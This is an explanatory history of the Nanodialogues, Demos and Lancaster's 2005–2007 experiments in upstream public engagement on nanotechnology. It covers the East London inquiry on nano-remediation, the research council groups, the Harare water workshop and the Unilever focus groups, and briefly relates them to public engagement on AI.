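# The Nanodialogues (2005–2007) and public engagement on artificial intelligence

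## Why nanotechnology became a test of early public engagement

The Nanodialogues were four small experiments in public discussion of nanotechnology, which the London think tank Demos and Lancaster University ran in 2006 and early 2007. In each, members of the public met scientists and staff from an organisation with decisions to make about the technology, while most of its uses were still undecided. Nanotechnology means making and handling materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where a substance's chemical and electrical properties can change. People concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) look back at the project because it was an early attempt to give the public a say before companies and governments had settled what a technology was for, and many of them want the same for AI. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), the Demos pamphlet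 behind much of the project's thinking, named AI among the fields in which fast innovation was raising ethical and social dilemmas.

### From informing the public to talking with it

In the 1980s and 1990s, British scientific institutions treated public distrust of science largely as a problem of education. In a 1985 report for the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, Walter Bodmer wrote that promoting public understanding of science was part of every scientist's professional duty. A national committee to promote that understanding followed. Critics used the term "deficit model" for the assumption behind this work, that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it and that more information will win them over.

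Two disputes in the 1990s undermined the deficit model, which explained neither well. At the start of the decade, officials assured the public that British beef was safe to eat, but in 1996 ministers had to acknowledge a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and a fatal disease in humans. The public had received plenty of official information about BSE, but it was wrong. In the same year, imports of genetically modified (GM) soya set off the second dispute. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) points out that people now objected to the technology itself as well as to the way officials used science.

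In 2000 a House of Lords committee concluded that public confidence in scientific advice to government was in crisis, and recommended that direct dialogue with the public become a normal part of science policy. Public dialogue here means an organised exchange between members of the public and scientists or decision-makers, with time to learn and discuss. The largest early trial was *GM Nation?*, a government-backed national debate on GM crops in 2003, and it disappointed nearly everyone. Its critics said it came too late to change the direction of GM research or the commitments of the main players. In *Moving engagement “upstream”?*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) also point to organisational, financial and political constraints, and to open meetings full of people who had already made up their minds. An earlier debate might have avoided the entrenched opinions, but it could still have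 run short of money and political backing.

### The case for moving upstream

Wilsdon and Willis turned the complaint about timing into a general argument for upstream engagement, which is public discussion of a technology early enough to influence its direction, before its uses and people's views of it are fixed. The term compares innovation to a stream, with research at its head and finished products near its mouth. They argued that by the time the larger questions about GM crops came up, governments, firms and research bodies had already made political, economic and organisational commitments, and little was left to discuss. Nanotechnology in 2004 was at roughly the stage biotechnology had reached in the late 1970s or early 1980s, so there was still time for such discussion.

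They also argued that the public should be able to discuss more than safety. Officials faced with a disputed technology tend to ask whether it is safe, because that seems like something they can calculate. Wilsdon and Willis thought this left out the questions that trouble people most: who owns the technology, who benefits from it and what it will be used for. They drew on Lancaster research into attitudes to GM and information technology, which found that policy-makers asked about the risks, while members of the public also asked who would take charge when something unforeseen happened and whether those people deserved trust.

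Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) recount in *Governing at the Nanoscale* that the UK's advisory committee on releases of GM organisms, for example, assessed the risks of one crop at a time, and the technology's combined effect on society and the countryside received little attention. No other official forum existed, so the political fight over GM took place in and around a committee that had no remit to deal with it. The problem is framing, the choice of which question is discussed and which options count as open. Brian Wynne, a Lancaster sociologist on whom Wilsdon and Willis relied heavily, objected that experts normally make that choice before the public is involved. On this view, holding the same conversation about risk ten years earlier would achieve little.

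Early discussion of new technologies had precedents. In 1973 a committee of American scientists under Paul Berg considered the hazards of recombinant DNA and called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, but all eleven members were men already working in the field. In 1994 a lay panel in London questioned experts on plant biotechnology for three days before an audience of more than 300, but its conclusions had no route into policy. Wilsdon and Willis concluded from such cases that a dialogue should also connect with somebody's actual decisions.

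The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Taverne rejected upstream engagement on the ground that nobody settles by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun. That is a question of fact, whereas upstream engagement concerns which research to fund and why, so his analogy hardly applies. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon raised a more awkward concern. Institutions that had once blamed opposition on too little public understanding might now blame it on too little public engagement, and administer dialogue as they had administered information. The government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 gave grounds for this suspicion, since it endorsed upstream debate partly because public scepticism might otherwise hold back technologies ready for exploitation. A year later, in openDemocracy's *Small talk*, Wilsdon himself complained that some supporters hoped to use early engagement as a preventive medicine and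 then stop worrying.

The argument about timing reflects the Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but cannot tell what its effects will be. Later the effects are plain, but investment and institutions have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. GM crops illustrate the problem. Nigel Poole, one of ten leading figures in the GM debate whom Kearnes and colleagues interviewed, remembered a lecture in the early 1970s that forecast the end of the chemical industry by the millennium. A public panel meeting then might have spent its time on a future that never came, and could hardly have anticipated a dispute over imported soya. By 2003 the crops, the companies and the objections were well known, but the companies had long since invested. Upstream engagement is an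 attempt to do something useful between these two stages. It cannot predict a technology's effects, but Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon suggest that a wide range of people, consulted early, may spot the applications likely to prove hard to control later, such as those with long lead times, large scale or little flexibility once built. Staff of the Environment Agency, the regulator that took part in the first Nanodialogue, were less confident. In *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology and the environment*, Irving, Bone and colleagues (2006) wrote that "we cannot know" whether anyone could have foreseen the course of GM science soon enough to hold a meaningful debate about it.

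### The 2004 inquiry and the government's programme

Nanotechnology offered a chance to try early public engagement. The United States had launched a national research initiative in 2000, and its funding reached about a billion dollars a year. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation known for attacking agricultural biotechnology, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. In the summer of 2003 the British government, anxious to avoid another controversy like the one over GM crops, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the technology's implications.

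The two academies put an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer advocate on the working group alongside professors, and sought the public's views through a survey and two workshops. Few people in the survey had heard of nanotechnology, and those who could define it were fairly positive about it. In the workshops, participants heard the technology explained and could question a scientist. They were enthusiastic about the benefits but concerned about long-term risks and who would be in control, much of which a survey alone would have missed.

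The academies published their findings, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), on 29 July 2004, and argued that most nanotechnology was still upstream in three senses:

- **Its direction was open.** Funders had yet to make many of the decisions on research money and infrastructure that would shape it.
- **Its social effects were uncertain.** The more radical ones were hypothetical, or depended on nanotechnology combining with other technologies.
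- **Public attitudes had not set.** The subject had barely reached the British media.

These conditions did not apply equally to everything called nanotechnology. Sunscreens, wound dressings and self-cleaning windows made with nanotechnology were already in production, and Irving and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the Nanodialogues were "not fully 'upstream'" in the sense of *See-through Science*. Kearnes and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the comparison with GM, because GM is a particular kind of application, while nanotechnology is a catch-all for many products and processes. A dialogue can therefore be early for one use of nanotechnology and late for another.

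The academies recommended public dialogue, and the government agreed, calling it "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". In August 2005 it published an outline programme with six aims. Three concerned the dialogue itself: helping citizens to understand and reflect on the technology, letting scientists and the public explore hopes and worries together, and getting institutions to respond. The other three were to maintain public confidence in the development of technologies, make scientific institutions more trustworthy and support citizens' participation in policy generally. These aims could conflict, since a panel that called for a halt to some use of nanoparticles would meet the first three very well but might do nothing to maintain public confidence.

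The programme mostly gathered up existing work, as the physicist Richard Jones observed the same day in *Public engagement in nanotechnology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. The main addition was a Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which Jones was to chair and which would draw lessons from the projects for nanotechnology and other emerging technologies. The Nanodialogues, one of three government-funded projects it listed, had begun in May. Their funding came from Sciencewise, then a new grant scheme for public dialogue on science run by the government's Office of Science and Technology (later the Office of Science and Innovation). When the government announced the grants earlier in 2005, Jones noted on Soft Machines that *GM Nation?* was at the back of everybody's mind.

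Taylor (2005), vice-president of the Royal Society, welcomed the programme in *The Government’s outline programme for public engagement on nanotechnologies* but found it unclear how the results would reach policy, and thought commissioning dialogues would tie them to policy better than awarding grants. A department that commissions a dialogue usually has a decision to make, whereas a grant-holder proposes one and then has to find someone to listen.

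### How Demos set up the Nanodialogues

Demos dealt with this problem by finding a sponsor for each experiment, a body that would be a partner in the dialogue and be expected to use its results. In January and February 2006, the Environment Agency sponsored an inquiry in East London into nano-remediation, the use of engineered nanoparticles to clean up polluted soil and groundwater. Two public funders of university research, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, co-sponsored the second experiment in May and June. The development charity Practical Action joined a workshop on clean water in Zimbabwe in July. The last sponsor was the consumer-goods company Unilever. Gavelin and colleagues date its focus groups to autumn 2006, but NANO2ALL's *Responsible nanotechnology R&I*, a later summary from a European Union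 project, dates the experiment to December 2006 and January 2007.

The project had four aims:

1. to experiment with new methods of upstream dialogue on nanotechnologies;
2. to frame the experiments so that they could inform institutions' decisions and priorities;
3. to produce ideas and practical resources for public, policy and scientific debate about the social implications;
4. to find wider lessons for public engagement in science and technology.

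The second aim addressed the complaint that earlier dialogues had no effect, but it left the new ones open to Wynne's objection that institutions choose the questions, because an organisation ready to use an answer generally has its own question in mind.

The project cost £210,000, and the sponsors helped fund their own experiments. Jack Stilgoe ran it at Demos and wrote the final report, *Nanodialogues* (June 2007), which presented nanotechnology as "a test case for a new sort of governance". James Wilsdon, co-author of *See-through Science* and head of science and innovation at Demos, sat on the steering group with Wynne and Phil Macnaghten from Lancaster. Matthew Kearnes, a research fellow at Lancaster, wrote up the research council experiment with Stilgoe, according to Participedia's *Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)*. Wilsdon and Willis had acknowledged an "enormous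 intellectual debt" to Wynne, Macnaghten, Kearnes and their Lancaster colleague Robin Grove-White. So the people testing upstream engagement were largely the people who had argued for it, although the steering group also had members from the sponsors, Sciencewise and government.

### Two projects easily confused with it

Demos and Lancaster were running another nanotechnology project at the same time, and a separate citizens' jury met in Yorkshire in 2005. A citizens' jury is a small panel of lay people that hears witnesses on a set question and gives a verdict or recommendations. The details below come from Gavelin and colleagues.

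| | Nanodialogues | Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability | NanoJury UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Demos and Lancaster, with sponsors | Demos and Lancaster | Cambridge's Nanoscience Centre, Greenpeace UK, *The Guardian*, a Newcastle University research centre |
| Main funding | Sciencewise | Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) | Greenpeace UK, the Newcastle centre and two nanotechnology research networks |
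| Cost | £210,000 | £226,000 | £45,000 in cash, plus staff time |
| Dates | May 2005 to June 2007 | January 2004 to April 2006 | June and July 2005 |

Kearnes was the lead researcher on Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability, an academic project whose report was *Governing at the Nanoscale*. After the interviews about GM, the team spent time in laboratories at Cambridge and Oxford to learn what futures nanoscientists had in mind. They then presented contrasting visions of the technology to five focus groups in London and Manchester, each of which met twice. On 5 November 2005, twelve focus-group members spent a day at the Natural History Museum with twelve nanoscientists, one of whom said afterwards, "I'm not as detached from the real world as I thought I was." The day went well, but the organisers had chosen the lay participants partly for their enthusiasm, so it is poor evidence of how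 such meetings would go with a wider public. No one asked the participants for recommendations.

The NanoJury UK jurors came from the Halifax area. Gavelin and colleagues count sixteen, Wilsdon twenty and Singh, in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, twenty-five. They first discussed a subject they had chosen themselves (young people, exclusion and crime), then spent ten evening sessions on nanotechnology, with six witnesses. The jury considered the whole field, whereas each Nanodialogue covered a single application or aspect. Its members wanted manufactured nanoparticles labelled and tested as if they were new substances, more openness about public spending on the research, and a role for public juries in overseeing it.

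Singh, who worked on the jury as a researcher, doubted afterwards that moving public engagement upstream was enough. The scientists and policy-makers listened to the jurors on nanotechnology but showed little interest in what they knew about crime, drugs and schooling. Even on nanotechnology, no sponsor was obliged to respond to the jury. In September 2005 the Department of Trade and Industry promised a response to the recommendations "in the short term", but when Singh wrote, it had neither sent one nor explained why not.

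## The East London inquiry into nanoparticles for cleaning polluted land

Unlike the Halifax jury, the first Nanodialogue had a sponsor that expected to have to deal with the technology under discussion. By August 2005 the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England and Wales, was receiving requests for field trials of nano-remediation, but its staff could not yet assess the risks accurately. Irving and colleagues say the Agency considered consumer products and land clean-up as subjects for its experiment. It chose clean-up because it had a defined role there, and because the Royal Society's 2004 report had recommended prohibiting the use of free nanoparticles (those not fixed in another material) in clean-up until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

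### How nano-remediation works

The best-known form of nano-remediation uses tiny particles of metallic iron. Contractors inject them into the ground, where they react with chlorinated hydrocarbons, a group of long-lasting pollutants that includes the pesticide DDT and many industrial chemicals. The iron gives electrons to these molecules, which lose chlorine and generally become less harmful. Nanoparticles react more readily than the same weight of larger grains, and they can reach parts of a polluted site that larger grains cannot. Irving and colleagues knew of 14 trials in the United States, and had heard of trials or commercial use in Germany, the Czech Republic, Italy and Canada.

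These trials had mainly tested whether the particles removed the pollutant. Scientists knew little about how far the particles travelled underground, what became of them, or whether they were toxic. A particle reactive and mobile enough to clean up a site might also do damage beyond it. Findings for iron might not hold for the other materials then under study, such as biopolymers for treating mercury.

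### A jury without a charge or a verdict

A recruitment company found 13 people from Walthamstow, Hackney, Stratford and West Ham, including two teachers, two nurses, a web developer and a full-time mother. All had signed up for such exercises and were involved in their local community. They knew beforehand only that they would be discussing technology and the environment, so the panel could not fill up with campaigners and enthusiasts as the open meetings of *GM Nation?* had. Demos paid them a modest sum. The Agency did not present them as representative of the public, and Demos admitted that choosing people already active locally may have given it a false picture of how engaged citizens are.

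The panel met on three Saturdays, 21 January, 4 February and 18 February 2006, for about 15 hours in all. Eleven experts spoke to the panel, ten from outside the Agency and one from its staff. The Agency put the total cost at about £75,000, including staff time.

On the first day the panel discussed new technology in general and then nanotechnology, which reminded some members of *Mork and Mindy* and the Teletubbies. Debbie Perry, a personal assistant in the City of London, recalls in *The road ahead*, a collection edited by Stilgoe, that the group passed round a moisturiser containing nanoparticles and rubbed it into their skin without asking whether it was safe. Polluted land came up only on the second day, when the speakers included an ecotoxicologist, who studied how new materials affect microbes and other organisms, and an academic who worked on urban regeneration. On the third day the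 panel heard from two specialists in regulation and from Doug Parr of Greenpeace, then worked on its recommendations well past the scheduled finish.

Demos chose to introduce nanotechnology before polluted land, and later conceded that this order might have exaggerated nanotechnology's importance for cleaning up land. If the panel had started with a polluted site, nanoparticles would have been one possible remedy among several.

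Demos dropped the charge, witnesses and verdict of a citizens' jury because it thought the courtroom language was antagonistic and better suited to a debate that had already split into two sides. It called the new format a people's inquiry, after the British public inquiry, which is held in public, though not run by the public, and usually follows a failure. Demos called the speakers "very important perspectives" and wanted them to explain both what was scientifically known and what was not. The panel had no set question and did not have to reach a decision.

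The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The Agency had planned a citizens' jury and still described the result as essentially that. The panel questioned experts and agreed on recommendations, the first of which amounts to a verdict. According to Gavelin and colleagues, the recommendations were mainly a way to sum up the discussion and give participants some ownership of it, rather than something for decision-makers to use. That fits the exploratory format but is in tension with the project's aim of informing institutions' decisions.

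### What the panel wanted and why

All 13 members endorsed the 12 recommendations, which they finished in March 2006. The first was that nobody should use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land until more was known about their long-term effects. The panel also wanted to require companies to publish their test results, good or bad. It asked for a register of all organisations involved in nanotechnology but could not agree whether to make it compulsory. Some members thought a voluntary register would help dialogue, while others thought a compulsory one would be more robust and do more for public confidence. The panel called for a new group of specialists and lay people to oversee research, monitoring, regulation and communication, with the power to recommend new areas of research.

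The other recommendations included clearer definitions, long-term research by companies, attention to nearby residents when choosing test sites, and a say for local communities and young people. Demos cautioned that the list recorded only what everyone could agree to and left out much of the disagreement. Demos grouped the wider discussion under the themes of uncertainty, openness and context.

The experts admitted from the start how little they knew. Several panel members asked why, in that case, anyone was going ahead, and one said that "we're the guinea pigs for this at the moment". They doubted that more research would settle everything. One asked whether a company that switched from iron to another particle would have to repeat the safety studies, which was also an open question for scientists. The panel accepted controlled tests in real environments but opposed full release.

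A panel member told Brian Bone, the Agency's speaker, that having so few case studies made it even more important for researchers to share results and standardise their tests. Bone agreed entirely. The panel wanted regulators to release information early, without waiting for the public to demand it.

The theme of context came largely from the panel's own surroundings. Without prompting, members brought up the site for the 2012 Olympic Games, part of which was polluted industrial land in East London. They feared that developers working to a deadline would override regulators and local objections, and one saw a precedent in the Millennium Dome. They also asked whether nanoparticles were a last resort, and whether they would do anything new or just make the same job cheaper. The discussion had moved from the technical question of iron in soil to who was in a hurry to clean the land and who would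 benefit. One member argued that regulators should focus on governing the people who made and used the particles.

The Olympic site also made some of the panel suspicious of the inquiry. They asked whether it was being held in East London because somebody planned to use nanoparticles there, and whether the authorities would go ahead whatever the panel thought. Some members called it a "paper exercise", and one suggested that governments took part in such things because they had to or because it made them look good. The physicist Richard Jones writes in Stilgoe's collection that when the purpose of an exercise is unclear, people can reasonably think it is meant to add legitimacy to decisions already made.

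In a note of August 2005, the Agency's staff wrote that the jurors would "not be able to influence decisions directly", because this was a research project, and that the organisers should make the limits clear from the start. Evaluators from the University of Liverpool thought the organisers had explained the purpose well, but found that some participants still worried about how the results would be used.

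### The official reply

In May 2006 four panel members took the recommendations to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which made the policy that the Agency carried out. They were promised a written response, and the Agency and Defra delivered it in September, answering each recommendation.

| The panel's request | The reply from the Agency and Defra |
|---|---|
| No nanoparticles on contaminated land until their long-term effects are better known | Agreed. They had asked industry not to use them, and would encourage any company interested in a field trial to control the conditions and assess the risks in detail first. |
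| A duty on companies to do long-term research and watch for unexpected effects | Agreed that companies should do this, but proposed to pursue it through discussions of good practice. |
| Compulsory publication of all test results | Refused for companies, because some results might be commercially confidential. Government would publish the research it funded on environmental risks. |
| A register of organisations | Offered Defra's voluntary reporting scheme, which ran from September 2006 to September 2008. |
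| An oversight group of specialists and lay people | Pointed to Defra's existing Nanotechnologies Stakeholder Forum. |
| Involvement of local communities | Kept planning consultations as the main route, but would encourage contractors to talk to residents before choosing a method. |

The Agency and Defra agreed most readily where the panel had endorsed something they were already doing, and they imposed no new legal duty on companies. They defended the voluntary reporting scheme by arguing that it would gather evidence about risks faster than a compulsory one. The panel had already supported Defra's efforts to set up such a scheme, so their response was closer to a partial acceptance than a refusal.

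The panel had asked for a body to oversee policy, but the Stakeholder Forum was a weaker substitute that existed to discuss it. Its members came from universities, industry and civil society organisations, and anyone could attend its meetings. The Agency and Defra asked the panel whether the forum was the sort of body it had in mind, and two panel members were invited to report to the forum on the inquiry.

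Gavelin and colleagues later recommended that institutions reply formally to public dialogues within a reasonable time, explaining what they would and would not act on and why. The September reply largely met that standard. Perry was less satisfied with how information reached everyone else. She and her colleagues had asked at the Defra meeting for findings to be more widely available, and in June 2007 she was disappointed to have seen no newspaper articles on the subject.

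### Whether the inquiry was upstream

The Liverpool evaluators, led by Kevin Jones, advised the organisers throughout and suggested a session in which the panel could question the purpose of public engagement. Jones was also a co-author of the Agency's report. Despite this involvement, the evaluators bluntly disputed the claim that this was upstream engagement. Trials had already taken place in the United States, and companies had asked to use the technique in Britain, so the technology was "already pretty far downstream". They also thought a regulatory case was an odd first choice for the project.

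The choice affected what the panel discussed. Wilsdon and Willis had wanted early engagement to cover ownership, benefit and purpose as well as safety. The panel did talk about profit and the pressure to redevelop land, but the evaluators counted eleven of its twelve recommendations as solely about managing hazards or making the public aware of them. They also found that members sometimes struggled to assert their wider concerns against the focus on land and regulation. Most of the speakers were scientists, and the organisers could not meet requests to hear from Defra or the local MP during the three days. They had to book the experts in advance because of busy diaries, which left the panel little chance to change direction.

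Demos could reply that, as far as anybody knew, no one had used the technique in the UK, and that the interests, risks, benefits and policies surrounding it had yet to take shape. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon found from interviews that upstream engagement was a contested idea, and this disagreement is a good example. The inquiry took place while the British regulator was still working out its approach, but after researchers and companies abroad had begun using the technology in the field. The panel might have influenced the conditions for using nano-remediation in England, but it could not influence whether anyone developed it.

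The evaluators argued that this did not matter much and the proper test was what the participants, the Agency and Defra had gained. That is a fair way to judge a public meeting, but it leaves aside the idea the Nanodialogues set out to try. The Agency's own conclusion also weighs against engaging the public very far upstream. Irving and colleagues thought early engagement would be most useful to the Agency once people understood, at least broadly, a technology's likely applications.

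### Whether it changed policy

According to Participedia, Sciencewise claims that the panel's recommendations led the Agency to change how it regulated nanoparticles in the environment. Sciencewise had funded the project and had an interest in its success, and the Agency's documents do not support the claim. The August 2005 note, written five months before the panel first met, shows that the government had already decided on a precautionary approach. The government had called on the Agency and others to work with industry to prevent the use of free nanoparticles in clean-up until the risks were better understood. The panel's first recommendation therefore matched existing policy. Irving and colleagues wrote that the issues the panel raised were "not new to us", and that they could not yet fully say how valuable the results were.

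NANO2ALL's *Nanodialogues (United Kingdom)* makes the bolder claim that the British government passed legislation on nano-remediation in the following months, mostly echoing the panel's recommendations, but it names no law. In September 2006 the Agency and Defra described only a request to industry and their hopes that companies would take care over trials, which suggests there was no statutory ban. NANO2ALL most likely mistook a policy for a law. It worked from published documents and made at least one other error, giving the London panel an MP for "East Swindon". But it did warn that the inquiry's effect was hard to judge, because the panel's recommendations were so close to those of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering.

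Where clean-up in the UK is handled through the planning system, the local authority is the lead regulator and consults the Agency about water, according to NanoRem, a European research project on nano-remediation. Because the request to industry was not a law, a council that had never heard of it might approve a scheme using nanoparticles. After the inquiry, the Agency planned to brief its specialists in area offices and contact local authorities. It also intended to work with Defra to get the department responsible for local government to encourage a reporting system, so that no proposal went through without proper thought about its benefits and risks. If the inquiry affected regulation, it was probably through these steps, but Irving and colleagues described only the plans for them.

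The inquiry had some effect on individuals. One member of the Agency's staff told the evaluators that the way the panel talked about risks had made them stand out in her mind, and a policy-maker said that the inquiry had challenged how she did her job.

### Agreement between the panel and the experts

The Agency argued that a panel which told it nothing new could still be useful. The 13 Londoners had begun with very different perspectives from the experts behind the 2004 report and had come to similar conclusions. Irving and colleagues thought this suggested that both groups had found the issues that mattered, and it gave the Agency more confidence that it understood public opinion. A cautious regulator has some use for evidence that ordinary people, given time and information, would also favour caution.

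But the two groups did not reach their conclusions independently. Nicole Grobert, the Oxford scientist who introduced the panel to nanotechnology, had served on the working group for the 2004 report, and Bone explained the Agency's own approach. The panel's first recommendation began "Given what we have heard". The panel's agreement with the experts shows that their caution made sense to attentive lay people, but it is weaker evidence that lay people would have identified the same problems on their own. The experts had less influence on the questions about the Olympics, deadlines and cheaper clean-up, so those questions are probably a better guide to what the panel added.

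Irving and colleagues recommended repeating such an exercise only where the Agency could act on the results in the short to medium term, or where a lack of evidence about public views might prevent it from doing its job. The East London inquiry met these two conditions only in part. Defra, not the Agency, was responsible for nanotechnology policy, and the Agency decided afterwards that its understanding of public views had already been good. Irving and colleagues also suggested planning only the first day in advance and agreeing the timing and scope of later sessions with the participants.

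The Liverpool evaluators had warned against treating the inquiry as a one-off. Six years later, *Improving Risk Governance of Emerging Technologies through Public Engagement* (Grieger et al., 2012) reviewed how governments had involved the public in decisions about nanotechnology, using nano-remediation as its case study. It found that public engagement on nano-remediation had been "extremely limited", although several countries had already used the technique in the field.

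## The research council, Zimbabwe and Unilever experiments

The Liverpool evaluators had complained that nano-remediation was too far along for upstream engagement. The sponsors of the second experiment were better placed to try it, because research councils decide which science gets public money years before there is a product to regulate. Demos then tried upstream engagement with a development charity and a company. NANO2ALL calls the East London inquiry by far the most publicised of the four experiments, and accounts of the other three rely heavily on material from the organisers and Sciencewise.

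### Two groups and the research councils

The two research councils, BBSRC for the biosciences and EPSRC for engineering and the physical sciences, wanted to explore whether the public could help shape research agendas, particularly where nanotechnology and biotechnology meet. Gavelin and colleagues describe the subject more narrowly, as the role of public engagement in the councils' decisions. The participants were therefore discussing how funders should consult people like themselves, rather than what the funders should fund.

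Demos and Lancaster recruited two groups instead of a mixed panel, one of full-time mothers with school-age children and one of young professionals who had said they were interested in technology. The organisers hoped that borrowing from focus groups would produce deeper discussion than a citizens' jury. According to Participedia, each group met twice, two weeks apart, and used material on nanotechnology and how the two councils funded it. Scientists and council staff also took part, and the process ended in June 2006 with a visit to the councils in Swindon.

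The participants supported basic research, done in public by publicly funded researchers. One scientist from the Nanodialogues told Gavelin and colleagues that people had been more willing than expected to accept science with no application in view. But the participants were sceptical about how those who govern science account for their decisions. They appreciated the councils' wish to open up but thought it needed more work, since dialogue would look very different at different levels of decision-making. The councils had asked how to involve the public, and the participants wanted that discussion to cover where research agendas come from and who sets them.

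That question did not survive into the formal recommendations. Only four members of the public came to the final session, where they wrote four recommendations:

1. Scientists should use plain English.
2. Scientists should be open about their work and go to the public, instead of waiting for the public to come to them.
3. The public should have a part at every level of the research process, in a form that suits the level.
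4. Engagement on nanotechnology should increase, and the latest science should inform it.

Gavelin and colleagues warn that the recommendations do not represent everyone who took part, and that their main purpose was to focus the last session, not to inform the councils' decisions. An official who read only the recommendations would have missed the most challenging part of the discussion.

Demos reported the findings to the councils in December 2006. The councils were still preparing their reply six months later, but eventually issued a joint response. *Engaging Research Councils?* (Chilvers, 2005) evaluated the experiment for the councils and Demos. The 2005 date comes from the University of East Anglia's catalogue and must be wrong, because the groups did not meet until 2006. The university offers no public copy of the evaluation, and Participedia lists the evaluation and the joint response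 but not their conclusions, so the published summaries do not show what the councils accepted or rejected.

Participedia, citing a Sciencewise case study, says that the results of the dialogues went directly into EPSRC's Ideas Factory of 2007, an exercise to consider priorities for £1.5 million of research funding, and that they shaped later funding of nanotechnology. It names no priority that changed and no project that gained or lost as a result. The organisers may well have presented the findings to the people making the decisions, but the claim does not establish that the findings influenced them. Gavelin and colleagues, writing in 2007, found little evidence that decision-makers were using the results of any of the nanotechnology dialogues.

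EPSRC's next attempt had a clearer effect. In 2006 the council had set up a Societal Issues Panel, with the same weight as its advisory panels on research opportunities and industry's interests. The panel backed a public dialogue on nanotechnology in healthcare, which Richard Jones describes in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. In spring 2008, while EPSRC was deciding which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund, members of the public met twice in each of four cities, with 22 people at each workshop. They discussed six areas identified in consultation with academics, clinicians and industry. They preferred early diagnosis and better-targeted drugs, and were uneasy about devices that would both diagnose and treat a condition because they thought these might take control away from patients. EPSRC's scientific advisers recommended funding the two areas the public preferred.

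Jones, who advised the research councils, thought the dialogue had a significant effect on the decision. Experts had also given their views, so the match alone does not prove this. The public at least had a decision to influence, though they were given a ready-made list of six options. The 2006 groups had been freer to ask who drew up such lists, but no funding decision depended on their answer.

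### Clean water in Zimbabwe

Practical Action, a British charity that helps poor communities choose and use technology, brought the most concrete problem. Governments had set a target of halving the proportion of people without clean water by 2015, and the charity wanted to know whether nanotechnology could help. In July 2006 it held a three-day workshop with Demos in Harare. Grimshaw, Gudza and Stilgoe write in *How Can Nanotechnologies Fulfill the Needs of Developing Countries?* that the two communities represented had real problems with their drinking water supply. Participedia lists six community representatives, including local farmers, and seven water scientists. Gavelin and colleagues also mention policy-makers and politicians. Unlike the British participants, those in Harare already knew the topic.

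The programme opened with an introduction to nanotechnology, so even here participants heard about the technology before discussing the problem. But they spent the rest of the first day on what was wrong with the water supply, and the scientists gave their views only on the second. Tawanda Majoni, who covered the meetings for the news site SciDev.Net, reported that participants discussed a recent South African trial of a nanotechnology-based drinking-water filter. On the third day they considered what changes in behaviour and the economy would be needed, and what scientists still had to solve.

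Starting with a need changed what counted as a useful answer. A filter that works perfectly in a trial is still no use to a village that cannot afford or repair it. Gavelin and colleagues list the issues that participants raised, and most were of this kind.

| Issue | What participants proposed |
|---|---|
| Affordability | A means-tested water subsidy, and an open-access approach that would allow the use of local materials |
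| Resources | Communities able to manage their own resources, and priority for local research on water |
| Awareness | Service providers who share what they know about technologies, for example through focus groups |
| Acceptability | Demonstrations that a new technology improves the water, and full community participation in projects |
| Sustainability | Local research and ownership, with the money and skills to maintain the equipment |
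| Policy | Tax incentives for joint public and private water projects, and a review of lessons every two years |

Hardly any of this is specific to nanotechnology, and most of it would apply equally to an ordinary pump. The list does not include the toxicity of nanoparticles, which preoccupied the East London panel. The people in Harare already had a serious hazard in their water, and they were considering who would pay for, own and maintain a remedy. Wilsdon and Willis had wanted upstream engagement to reach questions about ownership and benefit, and this workshop seems to have reached them more easily than the other experiments.

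The organisers also drew up advice for scientists in Britain, telling them to let need define the research agenda, bring in the eventual users and consult people before developing a product. But the organisers recommended collaborating with other countries when there was "a story to tell", meaning that possible applications were emerging. That is later than the upstream argument implies, and close to the Environment Agency's view that engagement works best once people can see roughly what a technology is for.

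Participedia also records the lesson that Zimbabwean scientists regarded community participation as vital but complicated, whereas British institutions often worked against it. Only seven scientists took part, so this is more an impression than a finding. Demos presented the results to the Nanotechnologies Stakeholder Forum of Defra, a British department with no responsibility for water in Zimbabwe. Neither Participedia nor Gavelin and colleagues mention any change in research or water supply that followed.

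### Unilever and the private sector

Demos struggled to find a company for the last experiment. In 2005 Jones reviewed *The Public Value of Science*, a new Demos pamphlet by Wilsdon, Wynne and Stilgoe, in *Uncertainties about public engagement* on Soft Machines. One of the three replied underneath that Demos had been asking companies to join the Nanodialogues for six months, and that none would "put its head above the parapet". He thought most science-based firms had not learned from Monsanto's experience with GM crops.

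Unilever eventually agreed. Its research staff and Demos wrote scenarios about nanotechnology in hair products, oral care and food, which four focus groups discussed before a final workshop. Participedia lists 28 members of the public and ten scientists in total. Gavelin and colleagues place the groups in Newcastle and London, Participedia places the experiment in Liverpool and London, and NANO2ALL lists Port Sunlight, Newcastle and London. Unilever has laboratories at Port Sunlight, near Liverpool, so the groups probably met in Newcastle and London, and the workshop was probably held at or near the laboratories.

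Demos had not published the findings of the Unilever experiment when Gavelin and colleagues wrote, and the summaries by Participedia and NANO2ALL do not include what participants thought of nanotechnology in their toothpaste or food. Participedia links to separate reports on the other three experiments but to none on this one. Demos reported to Unilever in 2007, but none of these accounts mentions a reply from the company or a change in its research. They show little more than that one large firm was willing to hold such a discussion.

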